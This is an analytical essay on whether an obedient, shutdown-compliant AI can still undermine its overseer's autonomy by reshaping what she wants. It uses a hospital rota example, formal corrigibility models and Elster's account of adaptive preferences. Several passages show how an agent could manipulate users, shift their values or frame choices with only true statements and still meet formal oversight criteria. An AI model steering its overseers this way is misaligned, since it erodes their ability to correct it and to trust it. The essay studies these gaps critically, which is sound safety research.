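# Can an obedient AI erode its overseers' autonomy by changing what they want?

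## Overseers, instructions and autonomy: the question set out

People now hand whole tasks to AI systems, while still saying what they want and stepping in when something goes wrong. AI safety researchers have mostly worried that a system might ignore its instructions or resist shutdown. Another worry is that even if a system follows every instruction and would stop when told to, working with it may slowly change what its overseer wants, and therefore what she tells it to do. Whether she can lose autonomy in this way, and how anyone could tell, depends partly on what makes a desire a person's own, which is an old question in philosophy, and partly on how AI systems actually affect the people who use them.

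In an invented example, a hospital manager cares about drawing up the staff rotas for her wards. The hospital buys an AI assistant, and she hands the rotas over to it. Later she says, sincerely, that she does not care about drawing them up. The assistant has followed every instruction she gave it and would stop if she told it to. Has she lost anything apart from a chore?

### What an instruction rests on

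The manager is the assistant's overseer, the person who instructs it and may correct or stop it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe oversight as supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system or its effects. They argue that oversight works only if that person has the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and "fitting intentions", roughly meaning that she wants to avert the risks she is there to avert. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise links the capacity to intervene to understanding when to act and having the control to do so. An AI system could undermine an overseer's intentions without reducing her power, knowledge or self-control. If the manager no longer cares about fairness, she will not intervene over an unfair rota, even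 if she can see every rota and stop the assistant.

An instruction is what the overseer tells the system to do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes it from several things people tend to confuse with it: what she intends, what her behaviour shows she prefers, what she would prefer if she were rational and informed, what is good for her, and what she values. The story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, is the standard warning about systems that follow the instruction but miss these other things.

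*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference is, mathematically, just an ordering of two options. It can be read as a disposition to choose one of them, as liking one more, or as judging one better all things considered. These can conflict. The manager might leave the rotas to the assistant every month and judge that the wards are better off, but still miss doing them. For simplicity, the example here assumes that all three have changed together, so she no longer chooses the task, enjoys the thought of it, or thinks she ought to be doing it.

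*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) roughly distinguishes values, which are what people really care about, from preferences, which rest on their current understanding of the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people construct preferences by judging the options on separate criteria such as fairness or convenience, trading those judgements off where they can, and then deciding. A preference can therefore reverse while every value stays the same. The manager may care about fairness to her staff as much as she ever did and prefer the assistant because its rotas are fairer. Or she may have stopped caring about fairness, and she would say the same thing in either case.

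She tells the assistant to spread the night shifts evenly because she prefers even rotas. If she had preferred something else, she would have given a different instruction, or none if she hadn't cared. An obedient system therefore acts on whatever preference she has when she gives the instruction, wherever that preference came from.

### Obedience and the ban on manipulation

Obedience here means doing what the overseer instructs, including stopping when told to. AI safety researchers usually want more than this, and their word for it is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for a corrigible system:

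1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them, although most goals it might have would give it an incentive to.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

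Obedience alone satisfies much of condition 1 but none of condition 2, because an assistant could do everything its overseer says while trying to change what she asks for.

The same paper also lists five formal requirements for an agent with a shutdown button, which Nayebi (2026) restates as the definition of corrigibility. The agent's goals must favour shutting down when someone presses the button. They must not give it a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise it should carry on with its ordinary task. The list covers manipulation only as a way of affecting whether someone presses the button. An assistant could therefore satisfy all five requirements and still breach condition 2 of the informal list if it talked its overseer out of caring about rotas but left her exactly as likely to press the button.

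Some writers deliberately leave manipulation out. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes the four conditions but considers only problems close to the first. This is reasonable because he wants to know whether people could switch off a catastrophically dangerous system. The researcher who blogs as TurnTrout thinks corrigibility requires both that people can correct an AI and that the AI doesn't manipulate them. He writes that the power to correct an AI is "small comfort if it manipulates us into making the modifications it wants".

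Bare obedience is also not quite what developers say they want. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its model Claude, that accepting oversight does not mean "blind obedience". They ask the model not to undermine people who are properly acting as a check on it, for instance by telling it to stop, and they distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following". Considering obedience on its own is therefore a simplification, but a useful one for seeing how much protection obedience alone gives an overseer.

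Adding the ban on manipulation is difficult. Soares and colleagues considered writing a penalty for manipulation into the agent's goals but thought this generally unsatisfactory. An agent that still stood to gain from misleading its programmers would have a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition didn't cover.

### What autonomy is

To be autonomous is to govern oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains this as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that do not come from manipulative or distorting outside forces. Freedom concerns whether a person can act on her desires, without constraints and perhaps with enough resources to make them effective, whereas autonomy concerns whether those desires are her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*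 (2002) adds that governing oneself does not guarantee having more options later. A prisoner may want what she has always wanted and be unable to get any of it, while a shopper choosing among a thousand products may be acting on a craving that an advertiser planted.

So if the hospital makes it impossible to draw up a rota by hand, the manager loses some freedom, though perhaps a trivial amount. Whether her indifference to the lost option is her own is a separate question, about autonomy. The philosopher Marina Oshana, whose view is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, doesn't separate freedom from autonomy so sharply. She holds that severe outside constraints take away autonomy by themselves, because an autonomous person needs actual power over the choices that shape her life. Losing the option to draw up rotas by hand is hardly that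 severe, but Oshana's point would have more force for someone whose entire working life ran through an assistant.

Welfare is also distinct from autonomy. The manager may sleep better and her staff may be happier, but this would not show that she came to her new attitude autonomously. Gabriel notes that many accounts of well-being include autonomy, so the two overlap, but one cannot infer either from the other.

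A person can also lack autonomy in one part of her life and have it in the rest. The usual example is the addicted smoker, who runs her life well but cannot control this one habit. Similarly, one can doubt that the manager's attitude to rotas is autonomous without claiming that she is no longer an autonomous person.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire one's own, and their tests fall into three families. Endorsement tests concern whether the person stands by the preference on reflection or with full information. Historical tests concern how she came to have it. Content tests concern what she prefers, or under what social conditions she prefers it, and whether that is compatible with autonomy or a decent life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, most accounts of personal autonomy are neutral about content, meaning they do not specify what an autonomous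 person has to value.

### Four versions of the rota example

The story so far leaves out how the manager stopped caring. Here are four invented ways of filling it in.

- Version 1, unnoticed adjustment. The hospital has reorganised itself around the assistant, and drawing up rotas by hand is no longer feasible. Her wish to do it faded without her noticing why.
- Version 2, learning. She tried both ways, by hand and with the assistant, and found the task dull.
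- Version 3, deliberate resignation. She thought the matter over and decided, for reasons she could give, to stop caring.
- Version 4, steering. The assistant's developers trained it on her approval, so that it came to produce whatever she tended to approve of. It framed her choices so that she would stop caring, for example by always presenting manual control as a burden.

The philosopher Jon Elster would call her preference in version 1 adaptive, because it has changed to fit her options. He used the term "character planning" for deliberate change of the kind in version 3. The assistant is obedient in all four versions, so an auditor who only checked that it had carried out each logged instruction would find no difference between them.

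The ban on manipulation does better only for version 4, and it may not cover even that. Soares and colleagues forbid the *attempt* to manipulate, and an assistant may not be attempting anything when training has merely pushed it towards the framings that win approval. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a definition that refers only to behaviour and its results, though they concede that it leaves room for influence on a person's mood and preferences. TurnTrout suggests asking whether the person would have ended up in the same place whatever she had wanted at the start. If a shopper asks an AI for help and would have bought blue shoes whatever her taste, the AI has probably manipulated her.

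Version 4 looks like manipulation by that standard, whatever the assistant intended. Version 2 does not, since a manager who had enjoyed the work would have gone on doing it. Version 1 is harder to classify. A manager who loved rotas and one who hated them would both now leave them to the assistant, so the outcome no longer depends on what the manager wants. But the hospital made the change, so it is unclear how much of the steering to attribute to the assistant.

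### The argument and its disputed premises

The worry can now take the form of an argument.

1. Obedience constrains how an AI system responds to instructions.
2. Instructions express the overseer's preferences.
3. The system's conduct can change those preferences, even while it follows every instruction.
4. Some changes of this kind reduce the overseer's autonomy.
5. Therefore, obedience does not guarantee autonomy.

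The conclusion only denies a guarantee, and a single exception is enough for that, so the argument could be sound even if such losses were rare. It also gives no reason to think that a disobedient system would be any better. Premises 1, 3 and 4 are enough to reach the conclusion. Premise 2 adds a reason why the overseer may fail to correct the loss. She bases her instructions on her current preferences, which may no longer include any wish for what she lost.

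Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it has one exception. If the manager instructed the assistant to leave her preferences alone, obedience would restrain its influence. That instruction would give her only limited protection, though. Almost any useful assistance changes what people want a little, as in version 2, so the assistant would need some way to tell which changes she meant to forbid. She could also withdraw the instruction once she no longer minded her preferences being changed.

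Premise 2 is disputed, at least as a claim about what people really want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that neither values nor preferences are necessarily stable or easy to elicit. An instruction may therefore be a poor guide to what the overseer cares about. The argument can survive this, because it requires only that her instructions vary with what she wants at the time. The objection is more serious for a later part of the argument. If people construct preferences temporarily from their values, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold, then a changed preference need not be a loss so long as the values behind it are intact.

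Few people would deny premise 3 outright. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats it as unavoidable that AI systems will help shape what people attend to, value and come to want, and cites users who grow emotionally dependent on AI therapists and AI romantic partners. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of design principles for AI agents, gives a more modest example. A company's payment account is unavailable, so an employee tells her agent to use her personal card this once and plans to claim the money back. The agent proposes the card again the next time, she accepts because it is convenient, and before long she is routinely advancing money to her employer. The agent never disobeyed her. However, the case is imaginary, and it shows a change in her habits, not necessarily in what she wants, since she may resent the arrangement every month. Experiments and studies of assistants in use are needed to establish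 how often AI systems change what people want, by how much and for how long.

Premise 4 is the one philosophers dispute. Every preference has causes that its owner did not choose, so influence alone cannot undermine autonomy. Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but they do not agree on exactly why. Feminist philosophers count adaptive preferences among their "hard cases". Some regard such preferences as clear failures of autonomy, while others think a person can hold them autonomously. Uma Narayan takes a permissive view, on which a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment chooses autonomously unless someone literally coerces her. By that standard the manager is autonomous in all four versions, even when she is steered, so her case does not support premise 4. Narayan chose this standard to limit when the state may interfere with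 people's choices, and it may not suit the oversight of AI. But a stricter standard meant to exclude version 4 must still count the manager as autonomous in version 2, where she only found out that rotas bored her.

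## What has been proved about agents that obey

Carey and Everitt prove that an overseer can expect no net harm from an agent that obeys her and meets two further conditions. Their abstract lists "retention of human autonomy" among the results, which seems to contradict the conclusion that obedience does not guarantee autonomy. However, the proof relies heavily on the two extra conditions, and the paper uses "autonomy" to mean something narrower than governing oneself by motives of one's own.

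### The shutdown model

The model covers one short episode between a human and an AI agent. Five things happen in order.

1. The agent makes an early decision, D₁, which may affect what the human asks for.
2. The human makes a request, H. If H = 0, she is asking the agent to shut down.
3. The agent makes a later decision, D₂, about how to respond.
4. The agent shuts down (S = 0) or carries on. To count as shut down, it must also have stopped any other agents it created.
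5. The human receives a utility, U, a number for how well things turn out by her values. Zero is neutral.

The model separates D₂ from S because an agent might decide to stop but be unable to, for example if it has already handed its work to other programs that keep running. The model doesn't assume that the human is rational, so she may ask for things that are bad for her.

Carey and Everitt suggest treating a single episode as a snapshot of a longer history, in which D₂ is the agent's current decision and D₁ is everything it decided before. A single episode could then be used to study slow changes in what people want. For the hospital manager, D₁ could be a whole year of rotas and how the assistant presented them to her.

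Obedience, in this model, means that the agent shuts down whenever the human asks it to:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The "do" means that we imagine setting the request to "shut down", whatever the human would otherwise have asked. If nobody has ever told the rota assistant to stop, it is obedient in this sense only if it would have stopped had someone told it to.

An obedient agent is little help to someone who makes the wrong request, so the second condition concerns the human. She is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse by her own values. Write U₀ for the utility she would get if the agent shut down, and "info" for what she has to go on:

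if E(U | info) < E(U₀ | info), then H = 0

E stands for the expected value, the average over what might happen. The human can ask for shutdown more often than she needs to, and someone who always asks for it is perfectly vigilant. The agent has to ensure that she is vigilant with probability 1. As Carey and Everitt point out, the property therefore holds only for a particular agent with a particular human. An assistant that has it with an alert manager might not have it with an exhausted one.

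These two conditions leave a loophole. Suppose the assistant lets the hospital's old rota templates go out of date, so that shutting it down would leave the wards without staff. Carrying on costs the manager 5 and shutting down costs her 20. A vigilant manager need not ask for shutdown, and the assistant never disobeys her, but she is still at −5. Carey and Everitt close the loophole with a condition they call caution, which requires that shutting the agent down would not leave her below neutral on average:

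E(U₀) ≥ 0

They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious.

### A chatbot that can manipulate its users

The paper's running example is a chatbot that developers have trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. If the chatbot carries on, the half of users who value the conversation gain 1 each, and the half who would rather stop lose 1 each. If it shuts down, every user gets 0.

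The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user. Manipulation reverses her request, so that a user who would rather stop asks to continue, and vice versa. The chatbot then decides whether to do what she asks or the opposite.

A chatbot that obeys the user's request without manipulating it ("respect-obey") continues for the users who value the conversation and stops for the others. Its average benefit is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. A chatbot that manipulates the request and then does the opposite ("manipulate-invert") also averages ½, because the two reversals cancel out. Carey and Everitt call this second chatbot "shutdown aligned" because it stops whenever it should. But it is not "shutdown instructable", because it would continue if someone told it to stop.

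They name only these two policies, but the same rules give scores for the other two combinations:

| Policy | Obedient? | User vigilant? | User values the chat | User would rather stop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | yes | yes | +1 | 0 | +½ |
| Manipulate-obey | yes | no | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| Respect-invert | no | yes | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| Manipulate-invert | no | yes | +1 | 0 | +½ |

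Manipulate-obey obeys its users perfectly but leaves them worse off. It first makes sure that each user asks for the wrong thing, then does exactly what she asks.

Oddly, the user in the table still counts as vigilant after manipulate-invert has manipulated her. Vigilance requires only that she ask for shutdown when she needs it, which depends on how shutdown compares with what the agent will actually do. This agent will stop without being asked if she would rather it stopped, so she doesn't need to ask.

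### Why the three conditions guarantee a benefit

The proof takes every situation in which the human might make her request and sorts them into two groups. In one group, the agent's conduct would leave her worse off than shutdown. A vigilant human asks for shutdown there, an obedient agent complies, and she gets whatever shutdown gives her. In all the other situations, what the agent does is at least as good for her as shutdown, since that is how the proof sorted them. Averaging over both groups gives

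E(U) ≥ E(U₀) ≥ 0

where caution supplies the second inequality.

This guarantees a minimum, which may be low. For example, a useless agent that always shuts down immediately, without harming anyone, meets all three conditions.

It is also hard to build an agent that provably meets the three conditions. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to them, but two of these, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that a developer who had this function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations instead, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or training the agent to spell out the consequences of what it proposes. They expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is such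 a strict requirement.

### What "retention of human autonomy" means

In their conclusions, Carey and Everitt interpret human autonomy as non-obstruction, an idea they credit to Alexander Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout. They introduce it by asking what would happen if the human changed her mind. The definition uses a list of other utility functions she might have had, each paired with the way she would then have behaved. An agent is non-obstructive if, in every case on the list, she would do at least as well with the agent as she would if it shut down. If the manager had wanted rotas that favour long-serving staff and had asked for them, a non-obstructive assistant would have left her no worse off than if she had no assistant.

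Manipulate-invert fails this test because it serves the user well only while she has the values the chatbot expected. If she instead cares only about whether the chatbot does as she asks, she scores +1 when it does and −1 when it doesn't. The chatbot always does the opposite, so she gets −1. Always shutting down would match her request half the time and give her an average of 0.

In another of the paper's examples, a user wants one of three options and the agent tries to maximise her utility. It does better than an obedient agent by manipulating her into misreporting her choice and then correcting for the error, provided it has correctly predicted how she responds to manipulation. If its prediction is wrong, her expected utility falls to −⅔. An agent that obeys her without manipulating her gives her +⅔ either way.

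Carey and Everitt prove that an agent obeys and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of preference and behaviour that preserves vigilance. The theorem is restricted to these changes, after which a human who was vigilant before would still be vigilant.

One half of the proof follows from the earlier argument. Changing what the human values doesn't affect whether the agent would obey a shutdown request, and she is assumed to remain vigilant, so she does at least as well as under shutdown. The other half takes an agent with some lapse and constructs a set of values for which that lapse is a disaster. For example, if the agent would sometimes ignore a request to stop, the proof uses a human who makes that request and for whom being ignored is extremely harmful. If the harm is great enough, she would have been better off with shutdown, so the agent is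 obstructive.

In this paper, a human keeps her autonomy if the agent would still serve her, or at least stay out of her way, even if her goals were different. This is valuable, but it is closer to freedom than to autonomy in the philosophers' sense, because the test takes each possible set of desires as given, wherever those desires came from. An assistant could make the manager indifferent to rotas and still pass the test, provided it would obey her if she started caring again.

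The theorem also covers only people who are vigilant. Carey and Everitt mention that a person might pay less attention to the agent after her preferences change, and indifference is likely to have this effect. A manager who no longer cares about drawing up rotas may well stop reading them, even though she would still be upset to learn that one nurse was working every weekend. The theorem does not cover her, because she has stopped being vigilant about something she still values.

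Critics of non-obstruction have also argued that it can forbid good advice. Suppose the manager is about to hand the rotas over permanently. This is worth 100 to her if she really wants free time, but only 40 if she really wants influence over her wards, and she hasn't thought much about which she wants. The assistant could suggest a trial month first, which would be worth 99 in the first case and 90 in the second. Strictly, the suggestion is obstructive, because it leaves her 1 worse off if she wants free time. Yet an assistant that cares about people's autonomy should surely help them find out what they want.

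Defenders of non-obstruction have accepted this point and proposed a margin that would let an agent reduce what the manager could otherwise have achieved by, say, 2%. They add that non-obstruction is a way of understanding why people want corrigible agents, and that nobody should train an agent on it directly. The margin deals with the trial month, but its effect on slow changes depends on the baseline. If the baseline were reset each month, an assistant could reduce what she could achieve by another 2% every time, leaving her after a year with about 78% of what was originally possible.

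### Influence that the conditions allow

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their conditions allow manipulation. An agent that meets them cannot avoid shutdown by threatening the human, deceiving her or withholding information. But it can still influence her mood, her preferences and her instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it also does enough good. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An agent that meets the conditions could also manipulate someone into being vigilant.

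For example, suppose the rota assistant's work is worth +10 to the manager, but if it carries on, it will also coax her into giving it control of the ward budgets, which is worth −3 by her own values. Carrying on is then worth 7 and shutting down is worth 0, so a vigilant manager need not ask for shutdown. The assistant meets all three conditions, because it would obey if she did ask, and shutting it down would not harm her. This would remain true for any harm from the coaxing up to 10.

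She would prefer an assistant that did the same work without the coaxing and got her the full 10. But in the model she can make only one request, to shut down or not, so she has to accept or refuse the assistant as a whole. A real manager could tell it to leave the budgets alone, but the conditions allow the agent to influence instructions about things other than shutdown.

The caution condition gives her some protection if the damage comes early. If the assistant has already coaxed her by the time she makes her request, and has done nothing useful yet, it fails the condition because shutting it down leaves her at −3. It passes if it has also done 4 units of good by then, since shutting it down would leave her at +1.

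All of this assumes that she still minds losing the budgets, which is why the calculation includes the −3. If the assistant also got her to stop caring about them, and we then measured her utility by her new values, the −3 would disappear.

### When the agent changes the values that measure its success

Before the chatbot in the example acts, chance has already determined whether the user values the conversation. But the definition of a shutdown problem allows more variables and connections between them, including cases where the agent's early decision changes the user's values. Carey and Everitt don't work through such a case, so the one below is an extension of their example and not one of their results.

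Suppose instead that the chatbot doesn't interfere with requests, but is so agreeable that every user who would rather have stopped comes to value the conversation. Each user asks for what she now wants, and the chatbot would stop at once if she told it to. All the users ask it to continue, and by their new values each gains 1, so the average benefit is twice what respect-obey achieved. The users are vigilant, since none of them would now be better off shutting the chatbot down. The chatbot is obedient, and it is also cautious, since shutting it down would not harm them. It therefore meets the formal standard in full, and it scores better than a chatbot that left its users' values unchanged.

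Half the users gain 1 and half lose 1 by the values they started with, so the average is 0. The half who started out preferring that the AI stop are no longer vigilant, because they lose 1 when it carries on and they don't ask it to stop. If three quarters of the users had started with that preference, the average would be −½.

The theorem still holds. If an agent meets the three conditions by a given set of values, the theorem guarantees a benefit by those same values. This chatbot meets the conditions only by users' later values, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a benefit by their earlier ones. The chatbot also passes the non-obstruction test, because it would stop if a user went back to disliking long conversations and asked it to. The test doesn't take into account that she would still dislike them if she had never used the chatbot.

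Treating the model as a series of snapshots has the same weakness. The rota assistant could pass a monthly check against the manager's current values every time, even if those values changed a lot over the year.

A rule of always using the original values would often give the wrong answer. Suppose the manager at first values drawing up each rota herself at 4, and the assistant saves her time worth 3. By those values, she loses 1 every month she uses it. In version 2 she finds the task dull, so doing it herself is now worth nothing to her and the assistant is worth 3. Judged by her original values, she is making a mistake every month, even though her values changed only because she learned something.

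One could avoid this result by describing version 2 differently. Perhaps she always valued interesting work, and has only discovered that rotas aren't interesting. Then her utility function never changed, and the discovery belongs under "info" in the definition of vigilance. This description seems right for version 2 but wrong for version 4, in which the assistant steered her. But the mathematics gives no basis for treating the two differently. Whoever applies the model has to decide beforehand which changes count as learning, which is close to the question the model was supposed to help answer.

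### Does the ban on manipulation solve the problem?

An obvious reply is that corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues first described it, already forbids manipulation, so a properly corrigible chatbot would never have tried to change its users. Carey and Everitt think that formalizing this ban would probably require a formal account of intent. They leave intent out of their three conditions, partly so that testers can check an agent without examining its internals. One could add the ban back to those conditions.

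This would help with an agent that is trying to change its overseer. But people can adapt to their circumstances without anyone deceiving them or intending them to change. In version 1, the hospital's reorganisation changed the manager, and the assistant made no attempt to change the manager.

An agent's own choices can also influence a human without the agent intending it. Carey and Everitt give a counterexample involving two designs meant to remove an agent's reasons for interfering with shutdown requests. In utility indifference, designers compensate the agent for being shut down, so that it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding the request. In causal indifference, the agent plans as if its actions could not affect whether the request comes. Both agents in the counterexample would obey a shutdown request, but both manipulate the human because the manipulative action happens to earn more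 reward in their ordinary task. As a side effect, she sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when she should. Her expected utility is −¼, which is worse than shutdown.

In 2018, AI safety researchers debated a thought experiment about a larger version of this problem. A corrigible superintelligence saves humanity from destruction and then gives people whatever they ask for. They ask for long lives, then for a virtual world, then for increasingly blissful states of mind, and they approve of each step. Eventually nearly everyone is in a permanent trance of contentment. A philosopher who stayed behind asks whether anything could be done for suffering wild animals. The AI agrees that the others would have wanted to help if they had thought about it, but they never did, and now they would disapprove of any interruption.

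Several critics doubted that this AI was corrigible. One argued that if it chose its behaviour for the effect on people, it was doing what corrigibility is supposed to rule out. Otherwise, the fault lay in human short-sightedness, and people could have reached the same end through ordinary technology without AI. The critic also pointed out that an AI built to choose actions people approve of now has no built-in reason to make them more approving later. The story's author withdrew the claim that such an AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. Another critic thought that a corrigible AI would still be a great improvement, because people could stop it after its first few bad actions, and that limiting its powers would make manipulation less likely. The author largely agreed.

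But the author still maintained that approval in the present leaves a great deal undecided. People could follow countless sequences of suggestions, enthusiastically endorsing each one, and most of these sequences might end badly. Another participant doubted that any objective line separates manipulation from education. Suppose someone asks an AI to help her survive, and it converts her to a religion because members of a congregation look after one another. Whether this is manipulation may depend on whom you ask, and an AI that relied on its overseer's opinion would repeat her mistakes.

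The story is fiction, so it can't show that such an outcome is likely. An AI that took its duty to inform people seriously would also have mentioned the animals before everyone became too contented to listen, so a stricter kind of corrigibility might have prevented this particular ending. The critics seem right that an AI which aims to change people is not corrigible. Their other point, that people could do this to themselves without AI, shows that the problem isn't unique to AI, but obedience could still offer no protection against it. People can approve of every step by the values they hold at the time and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

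### A later proof of corrigibility

In the simplest version of Nayebi's model (*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, 2025), an assistant proposes an action and can wait for the human's decision, disable its off switch and act, or shut itself down. It pursues five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and, last, doing its task. Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an assistant is always to wait for the human, and that doing its task never outweighs the other four goals.

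He also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can have either without the other. For example, an assistant might always wait for permission while its overseer keeps permitting something that harms her. Another might disable its off switch and then do her a great deal of good.

Nayebi borrows Carey and Everitt's proof to show that his own design benefits the human, but he assumes that the human is vigilant, while they require the agent to ensure it. If the manager stops checking the rotas after a year with the assistant, the assistant has broken no rule in Nayebi's design, but his proof that it benefits her no longer applies.

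The truth-telling goal also doesn't cover everything that might influence her. The assistant scores +1 if every sentence it utters is true and −1 otherwise. Nayebi reasonably argues that this removes its incentive to talk the human into pressing the off switch for false reasons. But in version 4 the assistant presents manual control as a burden, which it could do using only true sentences. It might mention every month that doing the rota by hand would take her four hours, without ever mentioning that she used to enjoy it.

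Nayebi also shows that an assistant which has learned the five goals imperfectly will still fail only rarely if its errors are small. Failing here means not waiting for the human, lying, or having side effects that the fourth goal penalises. Changing what the overseer wants therefore counts as a failure only if the designers track it as a side effect. The penalty is the average change in a set of measures of the state of the world, and his proofs hold whichever measures the designers choose. One measure could be how much the manager cares about drawing up rotas. However, the penalty applies to any change, in either direction and for any reason, so the assistant would also be penalised for helping her find out that the task bores her.

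## Sour grapes: preferences that change to fit the options

A rule that penalises every change in what the manager cares about does not distinguish between learning that rotas are dull and giving up on them because the hospital has taken them away. Elster tried to draw that distinction in *Sour grapes* (1982). The title comes from Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes on a high vine and walks off saying that they are sour and he doesn't need them.

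Elster thinks the discomfort of wanting many things one can't have can push a person into wanting less. He compares this to the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the strain between clashing attitudes. The person doesn't decide to change and may not notice that she has. The change happens "behind my back", as Elster puts it, through something like a drive.

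Elster was criticizing the kind of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Suppose someone fences off the vine. By this standard the fox loses nothing, because he already thinks the grapes are sour. But in the book that followed the essay, reissued as *Sour Grapes* (2016), Elster points out that the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for the fence. The hospital could make the same mistake. If it asked the manager whether she minded losing manual rotas, she would truthfully say no, but only because she had already lost them.

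### Five things that resemble adaptation

Learning is easy to confuse with adaptation. The economist Amartya Sen discussed farm labourers who are reluctant to move to the city for higher wages, and pointed out that their tastes might change once they moved. Elster thinks the reason for the change matters. If a labourer has learned what city life is like, his new preference is better informed and should count for more. If he has merely got used to the city, he would get used to the countryside again if someone moved him back. Elster therefore favours letting people try out alternatives without committing themselves, which is roughly what the manager did in version 2. But he warns that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would have "less substance as persons", even though their choice between town and country would be better informed.

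In character planning, a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and tries to change what she wants. She acts on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommended this. People who adapt tend to devalue what they can't have, and they often overshoot, ending up meeker than their situation requires, whereas people who plan try to value what they can have more highly. Suppose the manager gets 10 from drawing up rotas herself and 6 from using the assistant, and the hospital then stops her from drawing them up herself. She could come to think that manual rotas are worth only 6, or she could find such good uses for her free evenings that the assistant becomes worth 10. Either way she stops feeling deprived, but the second change leaves her 4 better off. These are only tendencies, and Elster says that in general one has to look at how the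 preference formed.

Precommitment means deliberately restricting one's own options, as when a couple marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. The preference leads to the restriction, which is the reverse of adaptation. If the manager had asked the hospital to close her access to the rota system because she kept revising rotas at midnight, her contentment afterwards would not be a sign of adaptation. But Elster warns that precommitment can turn into adaptation. After two years, she might still approve of the arrangement only because she has had no access.

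Other people can also manipulate what someone wants. The political theorist Steven Lukes had called getting others to have the desires you want them to have the supreme exercise of power. Elster accepts that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he doubts that this benefit explains the contentment. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he thinks that rulers can produce this contentment only if they are not trying to. In his view, subjects adapt because doing so relieves constant frustration, which they find intolerable.

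That argument is weaker for an AI system that learns from approval. If the manager in version 4 approved more readily once she cared less about rotas, the resulting rise in the assistant's score does help explain why her preference changed.

Wishful thinking changes what a person believes about her situation, while adaptation changes how she values it. Someone who misses a promotion might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a false belief, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is a changed preference. In the French version of the fable, the fox thinks the grapes are too green, so strictly speaking he has a false belief rather than a changed preference. If the manager has persuaded herself that the assistant's rotas are fairer than they are, seeing the figures could correct her, but they would make no difference if she had stopped caring about fairness.

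### How obedient work can remove an option

An AI system has to do very little to bring about version 1. The manager tells the assistant to draw up next month's rotas, and it does. Later she tells it to take leave requests directly from the nurses, and then to send the finished rotas to payroll in whatever format is quickest. Each instruction is sensible. After a year the nurses have stopped emailing her, her old spreadsheet no longer works with payroll, and the clerk who used to help has moved to another job. She can no longer feasibly draw up a rota by hand, although nobody decided to remove that option.

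If Elster is right about the mechanism, a person's own discomfort at wanting something impossible is enough to make her stop caring about it, even without a manipulator.

She could have prevented this by telling the assistant to keep the manual system usable. But she would have had to think of that while she still wanted the option, before she had any reason to believe it was disappearing.

### Becoming free by wanting less

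If freedom means being able to do what one wants, a person can become freer by gaining options or by losing desires. Berlin (1969) thought this absurd, because he could then make people free by conditioning them out of any desire he had decided not to satisfy. He therefore put more weight on what people could do if they wanted to, and less on what they actually want. By that standard, the manager in version 1 loses the same freedom whether or not she minds.

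Republican philosophers, who hold that a person is free only if she is not at anyone's mercy, have extended the argument. Suppose someone faces two doors, and a doorkeeper is inclined to shut one of them. If his goodwill were enough to make her free, she could free herself by flattering him. They consider this as absurd as becoming free by shedding desires, and conclude that she is free only if no one has the power to shut either door. By this standard, the manager was unfree even before manual rotas disappeared, if the hospital could have dropped them whenever it liked. So is anyone whose work depends on software that the vendor can withdraw. The standard is very demanding, since most of what people do at work depends on somebody's goodwill.

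Elster agrees with Berlin that losing desires through conditioning doesn't make people free, and he thinks the same of adapting without noticing. But he thinks someone who consciously shapes herself to want only what she can get, which he calls character planning, has a fair claim to be free, because a free person can do everything she *autonomously* wants to do. If the hospital has dropped manual rotas in version 3 too, the manager there has lost freedom by Berlin's standard but not by Elster's.

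His definition relies on knowing which wants are autonomous, and he admits that he can't supply a criterion for this. He can list ways in which wants fail to be autonomous, but he isn't confident that all other wants are autonomous. Instead, he offers signs that a preference has or hasn't adapted.

### Signs of an adapted preference

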